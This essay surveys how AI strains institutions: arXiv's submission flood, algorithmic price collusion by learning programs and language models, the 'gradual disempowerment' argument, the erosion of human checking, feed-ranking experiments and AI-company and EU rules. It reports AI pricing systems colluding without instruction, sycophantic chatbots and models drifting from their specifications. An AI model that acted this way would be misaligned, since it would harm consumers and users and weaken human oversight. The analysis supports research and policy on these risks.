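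At arXiv, the largest preprint server, volunteer moderators decide whether each submission meets basic scholarly standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in the next two. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026.

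On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its procedures. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write separate papers, and that AI has put this limit in doubt. Gault (2026) reports that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors for a large number of poor papers, which delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

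In terms of the letter example, submitting a paper again means giving something up, because an author who uses a slot on a thin paper can't use it on a better one. This deters only people who have something better to send, so it won't stop someone with a single bad paper, and it may force a productive researcher to hold back good work. The cap also has a large loophole. It counts a joint paper only against the person who uploads it (The Insider, 2026), so five colleagues could post ten papers a month by taking turns.

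Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, which was 4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap did not reverse the growth, but we can't tell from one month's total how many papers would have arrived without it.

arXiv's other new rules may suit the problem better. Since January 2026 a new author has needed an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address used to be enough. AI can't make an endorsement much cheaper, because the endorser's good name is at stake. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI text with errors such as references to papers that don't exist. This penalises carelessness without penalising the use of AI, which arXiv allows if authors disclose it. Nobody has published an evaluation of either rule.

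*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. They also reported that they spent a lot of time verifying what AI produced and leaned towards safer questions. Analysis and writing have become faster, but laboratory experiments and checking have not kept up.

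The number of published papers was growing long before AI. Jisc and Elsevier (2026) found that research output had increased eightfold in five decades and attributed this to a growing research community. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* puts the increase at 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 and argues that progress stayed constant or slowed over the same period. Universities were already judging researchers by how much they published, because papers are easier to count than progress. AI made that target much easier to hit, and Campbell's law would predict the result. Most of the incentive therefore predates AI, but AI probably explains much of the recent speed of growth.

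### When colleagues adopt first

In the examples so far, the pressure has come from a ranking system or a flood of easily produced text, but it can also come from other people's decisions to use AI. In a hypothetical department, nine researchers each publish two papers a year. If three of them start using AI and publish six each, the average rises to 3.3, and those who carry on as before fall well below it. If three more do the same, the average rises to 4.7. Each colleague who adopts AI puts those who abstain at a greater disadvantage, at least while the department counts papers.

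The tripling in this example comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), later published in *Nature*. According to Persuasion, the published version covers 41 million papers and reports that scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by almost 5 per cent, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent.

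Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably did not cause all of the difference in output. That may not matter to a young researcher deciding whether to use AI, since a hiring committee will see the longer list of publications either way. If she adopts it, she will also tend to move towards subjects with plenty of data, where AI helps most. The narrowing of science could then result from many separate career decisions, without anyone intending it.

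### Two petrol stations

A rival's software can change how companies compete. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns €10 an hour when both charge a high price and €6 when both charge a low price. A station that undercuts the other earns €14 an hour until the other matches it, and both then stay at the low price for the rest of the day.

A station that keeps its price high all day earns 24 × 10 = €240, provided the other does the same. If it undercuts a rival who takes 16 hours to respond, it earns

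14 × 16 + 6 × 8 = €272

so undercutting pays. If the rival has software that responds within an hour, it earns only

14 × 1 + 6 × 23 = €152

When both stations have fast software, neither gains by cutting its price, so the high price can last without any agreement between them. If only one has it, that station can still profitably undercut its slower neighbour, so the high price is unlikely to last, which benefits drivers.

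Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that programs can learn such a strategy on their own. They had Q-learning programs, the type that learned to polarise simulated readers, set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program could see past prices and was designed to maximise its own profit. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate.

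In markets with two sellers, profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices gradually went back up over the following rounds. Economists look for this pattern of punishment and forgiveness in a cartel. Adding more sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

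The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market where nothing else changed. For such reasons, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, doubt that Q-learning poses much of a threat in practice. This is a good objection to concerns about Q-learning, but newer systems don't start untrained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices, and the models quickly settled above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

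### German petrol and American rents

The best-known field evidence on algorithmic pricing comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had detailed price records but no list of which stations used the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

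Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An early version of the study, from 2020, estimated that rise at 28 per cent and found that it began about a year after the second station adopted. This fits the example of the two stations well, and the delay suggests that the software, or the people running it, took time to learn that price cuts were unprofitable.

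The weak point is how the researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software. A station might start changing its prices more often because of something else, such as new management, which could also have raised its margins. The researchers tried to address this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which depend less on local conditions. New management also would not easily explain why margins rose only where the competitor had changed too.

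AI seems to have done more in these markets than speed up a change that was already happening. Station owners watched one another's signs long before 2017, and economists have known for decades that quick responses help keep prices high, but margins rose after the software arrived, and only where both sides had it.

Courts have found price-fixing cases easiest when people agreed on prices before software set them. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors on Amazon's marketplace, using software to carry out the agreement. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement to treat high prices as a conspiracy, and two programs that separately learn to avoid a price war have not obviously made an agreement.

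Many recent cases fall in between, because competitors buy their software from the same supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same pricing software. It held that licensing the same software did not restrain trade when the hotels had not agreed with one another to follow its recommendations.

RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, was in a weaker position because its software drew on private data from competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. The settlement would stop RealPage's software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would let the company train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old.

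*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Calder-Wang and Kim, found that landlords who used pricing software raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in downturns, so part of the software's effect was better pricing. The rest looked more like coordination than competition, and the paper estimates that it added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected buildings.

The settlement is a fairly good example of adaptation because it lets landlords use software but removes the input that most resembled competitors exchanging secrets. The same restriction would do little about the German petrol stations, where prices are public by law and the software needs only those prices to detect a rival's cut.

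## Institutions that need people less

Petrol stations with pricing software still need drivers, and a newspaper that rewrites its headlines for a feed still needs readers. Being needed gives people some power, even over institutions that treat them badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI systems did so much that institutions no longer needed people, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, even if no AI system tried to seize power. The paper is about a structural risk to whole societies, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in single conversations with Claude.

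### The argument

The argument covers economies, states and cultures, and goes roughly as follows:

1. These systems serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, consent and attention.
2. AI can replace these contributions.
3. Competition rewards the companies and governments that replace them.
4. As the systems depend less on people, they have less incentive to serve them.
5. A loss of influence over one system makes it harder to correct the others.
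6. Therefore people could gradually lose their influence over all three, perhaps for good.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

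A made-up example shows how a government's financial incentive to fund schools could disappear. Suppose a government taxes all output at 30 per cent and spends €10 billion on schools. While people do most of the work, the schooling eventually adds €40 billion to output, and the government collects €12 billion of that in tax, a net gain of €2 billion. If AI did most of the work, the same schooling might add only €10 billion to output, and the government would collect €3 billion, a net loss of €7 billion. Voters could still demand good schools, but the schools would no longer pay for themselves through taxes.

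Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems also produced and passed on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training text, and unrelated models can now easily adopt the same character.

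### Whether being needed is enough

There is good evidence that modern economies depend on people. Pay for work has equalled about 60 per cent of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' taxes and military service. South Korea and Taiwan are among their examples of autocracies that needed educated workers and became democracies within two generations.

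Institutions have often depended on people without serving them. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers for almost everything. The Gulf monarchies rely on migrant workers who have few political rights. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what they provide, for example by striking or leaving.

Some people also do well without being needed. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger workers expect to retire one day. So being needed is one of several sources of people's power, and losing it would do less damage where the others are strong.

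### States that live on oil

The closest existing comparison is "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil exports instead of taxes on citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think such governments can more easily ignore the public, and that a government dependent on taxes from AI companies could come to resemble them.

Political scientists disagree about how far oil has this effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for resource income to make a country less democratic.

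Jørgen Andersen and Ross then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s, when governments took over income that had previously gone to foreign oil companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the money. The comparison with oil would fit AI best if AI profits came from a few companies that the government could easily tax or control.

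The oil evidence is better at explaining why autocracies last than at predicting the collapse of democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Rich democracies that adopt AI are more like Norway than like those autocracies. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous public services but little say in government, which suggests that people could lose influence without becoming poor.

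The comparison with oil states may be too reassuring in one respect. Even an oil state needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could eventually do much of their work too, and every state so far has been constrained by its need for such people.

### Whether adoption is too slow

Even if AI can do people's work, employers may take decades to let it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies, rather than a new species with a will of its own. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: inventing a method, making products, early use of those products, and reorganising work around them. According to an estimate in the slides,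 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Later surveys also found limited use. According to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, 80 per cent of firms in a large survey reported no effect on productivity or employment. In the last quarter of 2025, 38 per cent of employees said their workplace had adopted AI, almost the same as in the previous quarter. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey in which 14 per cent of workers used generative AI daily and 6 per cent used agents. These figures date from August 2026 or earlier, and models have improved a good deal since.

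Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their position, but they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that the framework holds unless there is a sudden break with past trends, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He added that this possibility did not worry him much.

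The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything people can, but better. Another critic, in the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, suspects that Narayanan's own view leads over a few decades to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If the critic has read him correctly, slow adoption would delay gradual disempowerment but not prevent it. The delay would still be valuable because workers and voters would have more time to change the rules while institutions needed them.

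### Competition and young workers

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the replacement of people by AI. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, and the system does not need rest. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws when they hire people, but have few equivalent obligations when they use AI. Governments have their own reasons to automate, such as fear of falling behind a military rival.

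Companies may even stop training people before AI can do their jobs. Suppose a law firm loses €60,000 a year on a trainee for three years, then gains €40,000 a year from her for ten. It spends €180,000 to earn €400,000. If the partners expect AI to take over her work five years after she starts, she will bring in only €80,000, so they don't hire her. Even if they are wrong about the AI, in ten years the firm will have fewer experienced lawyers and a stronger reason to buy AI.

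Recent employment figures partly fit this example. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in the total number employed.

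These studies do not settle whether AI was the cause. Employers had other reasons to hire less after 2022, including higher interest rates. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). If companies are hiring fewer beginners but still employ about as many people overall, the economy depends on people nearly as much as before. The figures may therefore be an early sign of replacement, but they are not evidence that people have lost economic power.

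Competition also leaves institutions some choice. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, argues that predictions of doom and of abundance both imply that people must surrender to the inevitable. In a modest example of refusal, when commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts for training students on their products, some schools built free public databases of the law instead. The schools could afford to do this, but a company whose competitors have halved their costs may not be able to afford a similar refusal.

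### Owners, voters and laws

People own the AI companies, directly or through pension funds, so they would still receive the profits, but they could lose power anyway. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy owned a great deal before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A family whose investments grew by 3 per cent a year in an economy growing by 20 per cent would be a third richer after ten years, but its share of the economy would have fallen by more than three-quarters.

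The aristocracy lost its power to entrepreneurs, who were also people, so its decline doesn't show that everyone can lose power at once. For that to happen, owners would also have to lose control of what they own. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, because owners who insist on checking every decision would fall behind those who let AI systems decide. Much would depend on whether owners could still replace the system or sell the company, though neither option would help people who own no shares.

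Voters will remain human as well, and in a democracy they can vote to tax AI profits or ban automated policing. But an election result takes effect only if officials and security forces respect it. Today, a government that wanted to ignore a result would need many people to cooperate, whereas one with automated police might need very few. Which jobs AI takes over first therefore matters a great deal, because an automated tax office would leave voters with far more power than an automated army would.

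Laws can also protect people long after the incentives behind them have gone, because changing a constitution takes time and usually provokes public debate. However, governments have revoked rights and seized property before, and laws work only if somebody enforces them. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, citizens might not understand their own rights without AI help. Laws seem likely to slow gradual disempowerment, but those laws would be more secure if people kept some other means of defending them.

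### How losses could spread

A government might deal with lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make the political system responsible for supporting people. People who once funded the government would depend on its payments instead. If it stopped listening to them, they would have no taxes to withhold in protest, and the government could threaten to stop their payments.

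Kulveit and colleagues also argue that influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. But public opinion and governments eventually turned against smoking, which shows that influence between systems can also correct harm. The argument that losses will spread faster than corrections therefore depends on their claim that competition pushes economies, states and cultures in the same direction. If competition were weak in one of these systems, people could use that system to repair the others.

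### Expertise, judgement and personal ties

When an institution stops serving the public, people inside it might notice and try to change it. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI weakens people's ability to do this. They call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey expect most of the damage to come from AI working as intended, not from misuse.

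They make three charges:

- **AI erodes expertise.** When one employee takes over from another, she learns the job and adapts it to new circumstances. An institution that gives the job to a machine loses this, and its staff get out of practice.
- **AI cuts short the making of decisions.** If software decides which medical bills an insurer pays, patients may never learn the reason, and no employee has to apply a rule and notice that it is unfair. Hartzog and Silbey contrast this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting a missile warning that turned out to be false.
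- **AI isolates people.** Colleagues who deal mainly with agreeable software get less practice at handling disagreement. In a survey of people who had received useless AI-written work from a colleague, 42 per cent came to see the colleague as less trustworthy.

The evidence for these charges is uneven. Much of the evidence Hartzog and Silbey cite on lost skills comes from workers' reports about their own thinking. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice makes people less willing to repair a relationship, which gives some support to the charge of isolation. The claim that AI rarely produces original ideas has not held up, because AI has since solved mathematical problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for years.

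Hartzog and Silbey also argue that correct AI makes staff less skilled and incorrect AI creates extra work, so the institution is worse off in both cases. This argument leaves out the benefit of the correct answers. A hospital that misses fewer cancers with AI might reasonably accept some loss of skill among its doctors, though it would still need enough skilled doctors to notice the software's mistakes.

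According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be rather than as they are. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, reports his example of a person who cannot afford a lawyer and whose only alternative to imperfect help from AI may be no help. He is right that the effects will differ from one use to another. But the client benefits immediately, while a court's loss of experienced staff might take twenty years to show, so a comparison made today could miss that loss.

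Paul Horwitz, reviewing the paper in Jotwell, doubts that AI is the original cause. He argues that respect for rules and roles was already declining, and cites the 2020 staff revolt at the *New York Times* that ended with the opinion editor's departure. He thinks AI is making that decline worse. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the paper but says its criticism applies to current generative AI, not to every possible kind.

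The loss of expertise could make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse, even if "death sentence" is too strong. An institution that decided to rely on people again might find that nobody still knew how to do the work.

### Handing over decisions

Leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly in November 2026 about whether humans should give up decision-making power to AI. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand this power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

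Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is clear for a car but less clear for a public office. Suppose a city lets AI recommend who gets housing, then stops checking most recommendations because they are usually sound, and later does the same with school places and police patrols. Each is a task, and no one ever votes to let AI govern the city, but together these tasks make up much of what its government does.

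*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how checking can lapse in this way. Organisations most want AI's help with decisions whose results are hard to judge. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to see, so trust in the AI grows, staff check its work less, and other organisations copy the practice.

The leaders' statements are weak evidence about what will happen. The leaders are competitors with reputations to protect, and even a sincere promise to keep people in charge does not remove a customer's incentive to stop checking the AI's work. But the statements suggest that openly giving up human control would be unpopular, which should make it easier for legislators to require a person's approval for certain decisions.

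### What would count for or against the thesis

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of national income, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. Some possible findings bear more directly on particular steps of the argument:

| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI replaces people's work | Labour's share falls for years while output grows | People who lose jobs find other well-paid work, and labour's share holds |
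| Competition rewards replacement | Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground | Such companies do as well as their rivals |
| Governments serve people less as they need them less | Governments that live on AI profits cut schooling or restrict protest more than similar governments do | They maintain or extend services and rights |
| Losses spread between systems | AI companies gain political influence as workers lose bargaining power | Voters, courts or unions win back what workers have lost |

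A few years of rising wages would be weak evidence against the thesis that AI will make institutions need people less. In one model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human workers more productive, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. This makes the thesis hard to refute early on, which is both a weakness and a reason for caution.

Comparing countries would be more informative, because some governments will probably come to rely on AI profits years before others. Researchers could then check whether schooling, voting rights and freedom to protest change first in those countries, much as Andersen and Ross compared oil states before and after the 1970s.

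## Ways to change the objective, the measurements and the rules

Companies that run feeds and chatbots can look for slow changes in their users, and can tune their systems for something other than immediate approval. They can also publish limits on what their systems may do, and governments can impose their own. These steps all depend partly on measurement, because a company can't correct a preference shift it hasn't noticed, and a regulator can't easily prove one that nobody has measured.

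### Why a two-week test misses a slow change

Suppose a new version of Ruth's feed will eventually raise the share of readers who would pick a trial story over a council story by 5 points, and every two months readers move half of the remaining distance. After t days the effect is

5 × (1 − 0.5^(t/60))

That comes to about 0.75 points after two weeks and 4.4 points after six months. The number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a 0.75-point effect takes about 45 times as many people as detecting a 5-point effect.

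A big platform has enough users for that. Its main problem is that the engineers can't work out where the change will end, even from an exact estimate of 0.75 points, since a shift that had already levelled off would give the same figure. Early and late effects can also have opposite signs, as in Facebook's clickbait experiment. If the company then gives everyone the new feed, it has nobody left to compare them with.

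The remedy is to leave a random group, perhaps 1 per cent of users, on the old feed for a year or more. These users lose out if the new feed is better. Analysts also have to count everyone they assigned to each group, including people who quit. Otherwise a feed that drives away the readers who dislike it will look good among those who remain. If the company records only engagement, it can still learn little, because a year of clicks would show that Ruth reads more about trials but not whether she is glad of it.

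### Asking people later

Surveys months after a change can fill part of that gap, but people stop answering. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a six-month trial of alternative feeds. They received 16,823 responses to their sign-up survey, 5,700 to a survey just before the American election of November 2024, and 3,739 to another in January 2025. They found no significant differences between people who dropped out and people who stayed, but any survey that loses this many people needs to check for such differences.

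The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. This does limited damage in a randomised trial, because both groups answer the same questions and most of the effect cancels out. It is a bigger problem when a company uses the answers to rank a feed, because the wording then affects what people see next.

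A company could also forecast preference shifts before release. Carroll and colleagues have so far tested their forecasting method on simulated users. It relies on an assumed rule for how people choose, and it works best with records from many different recommenders. A long-running comparison group would show whether a forecast was right.

### What outsiders can measure

Researchers can study a feed without the company's help if users install a browser extension, as in the trial by Stray and colleagues. However, their extension did not work on mobile apps, where most people use social media. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* instead describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose open design let the researchers control the ranking themselves.

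The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on how TikTok handles access to public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Better access would help, but researchers can't tell from public posts alone how people would have changed under a different ranking. They would need a comparison group, which on most platforms only the company can create at scale.

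### Ranking by stated preference

TikTok users can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. Suppose each second of viewing adds 0.1 to a topic's score and the button subtracts 5. A teenager who watches four dieting videos for 30 seconds each and then presses the button still raises the topic's score by 12 − 5 = 7.

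The Commission has suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. This would help the teenager in the example. But many people rarely press feedback buttons, so the company would have to guess what they want from the choices of those who do. People who post videos could also start asking viewers to press "more like this", as they already ask for likes.

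Ranking by stated preference can also narrow a feed by removing posts from the other political side, as it did in the simulation by Milli and colleagues.

### Ranking by approval across divides

"Bridging" algorithms favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version multiplies the approval rates of two groups instead of averaging them. If 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans like one post, and 45 per cent of each group like another, the first post has the higher average, at 50 per cent to 45. The second post ranks higher under the bridging algorithm because its product is 0.20, compared with 0.09 for the first.

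Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings, some closer to this idea than others. The study included 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. An extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of some participants, while a comparison group kept their normal feeds. The table shows the effect on an index of hostility between party supporters, in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on hostility |
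| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy stereotype | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value | Not significant |
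| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Together, the five reduced the index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, which Stray and colleagues equate with two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. The gap shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party.

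This effect is small and concerns one of ten main outcomes the researchers chose in advance. They found no significant change in news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a shift of similar size on X, so the result is probably not due to chance.

The trial lasted longer than the roughly three months users typically take to adjust to a new ranking. It did not test whether the change would last after participants returned to the normal feed, because they answered the final survey while the new rankings were still running.

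The rankings had little effect on engagement. On average, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A company that says it can't afford a healthier feed may therefore be wrong, at least about X. Diverse Approval, the ranking built most directly on approval from both sides, was an exception. It significantly reduced time on X and did not significantly reduce hostility.

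Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued, or shown them things they found unpleasant. A company that measured only time spent on X could miss the worse experiences.

Two other experiments are also encouraging. On Bluesky, an alternative ranking gave users a more accurate picture of social norms without making the platform less enjoyable. A study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* found that feeds can be less divisive and misleading than ones ranked by engagement. Jason Burton, one of the researchers, says platforms may still hesitate to adopt a new algorithm if it threatens their revenue.

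An experiment with a few thousand scattered users can't show how writers would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect writers to be more constructive, which is plausible, but Facebook had similar hopes for its 2018 ranking change. A predicted bridging score is another proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. Publishers could learn which phrases a language model counts as bridging, or write bland posts that offend nobody.

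### Feedback after a delay

A developer could ask users a month later whether the chatbot's advice had helped, then reward or penalise that advice based on their answers instead of a thumbs-up given on the day.

The first difficulty is that satisfied and dissatisfied users may answer surveys at different rates. Suppose 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice and 200 regret it. If 10 per cent of the satisfied users answer the survey but only 5 per cent of those with regrets do, the developer gets 80 good reports and 10 bad ones. Regret appears to affect 11 per cent of users when the true figure is 20 per cent.

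Delayed ratings also make it hard to know which of a month's conversations deserves the credit or blame. A longer delay gives the chatbot more time to change the person who will judge it, so delayed ratings would do little about false beliefs that users still hold when they give the rating. A developer could reduce this problem by checking facts about the user's life, such as whether she still sees her friends, as well as her satisfaction.

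### What companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

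In the new version of its Model Spec, OpenAI recognises that a person's immediate wishes can conflict with what she would want on reflection. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against models that optimise for immediate approval and against models that privately decide what a person "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about her later view as a decision she has already made.

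This seems a sensible compromise. It would let Alice's health assistant remind her of her diet but still order the burger. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

Other promises concern OpenAI's own aims. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) forbids models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. It also rules out using them for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly accepts reliance on the chatbot only where the person would endorse it on reflection.

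Outsiders can check some of this by sending a model test questions and seeing whether it flatters them or pushes a paid plan. OpenAI has published a set of such tests. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between how models behave and what their developers' own specifications require, and cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that current models do not fully reflect its new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

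Finding out whether a chatbot makes people dependent takes weeks of real use and a comparison group, so short tests can't show it. OpenAI's promise about time on site is even harder to check, because the evidence is in the company's training rewards and launch decisions. The promise also lets the company decide which time is beneficial. Because it is about intentions, a developer could technically keep it while always releasing whichever version people happened to use most.

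### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act legally requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks that come from their design and algorithms, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. These duties apply whether or not the company meant to harm anyone. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said the law "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

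The Commission has applied this to addictive design three times in 2026. In February it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) states that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' wellbeing. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in turnover it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

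In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on Meta, which Euronews covers in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, Meta could be fined up to $12 billion if it does not disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

The third finding, in November, concerns what TikTok's feed shows and is the closest to Ruth's case. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls the problem a "rabbit hole effect". People who watch videos about sadness or body image get more of them, which may worsen their anxiety or an eating disorder. The Commission objects to this feedback loop without alleging that anyone intended to make teenagers ill.

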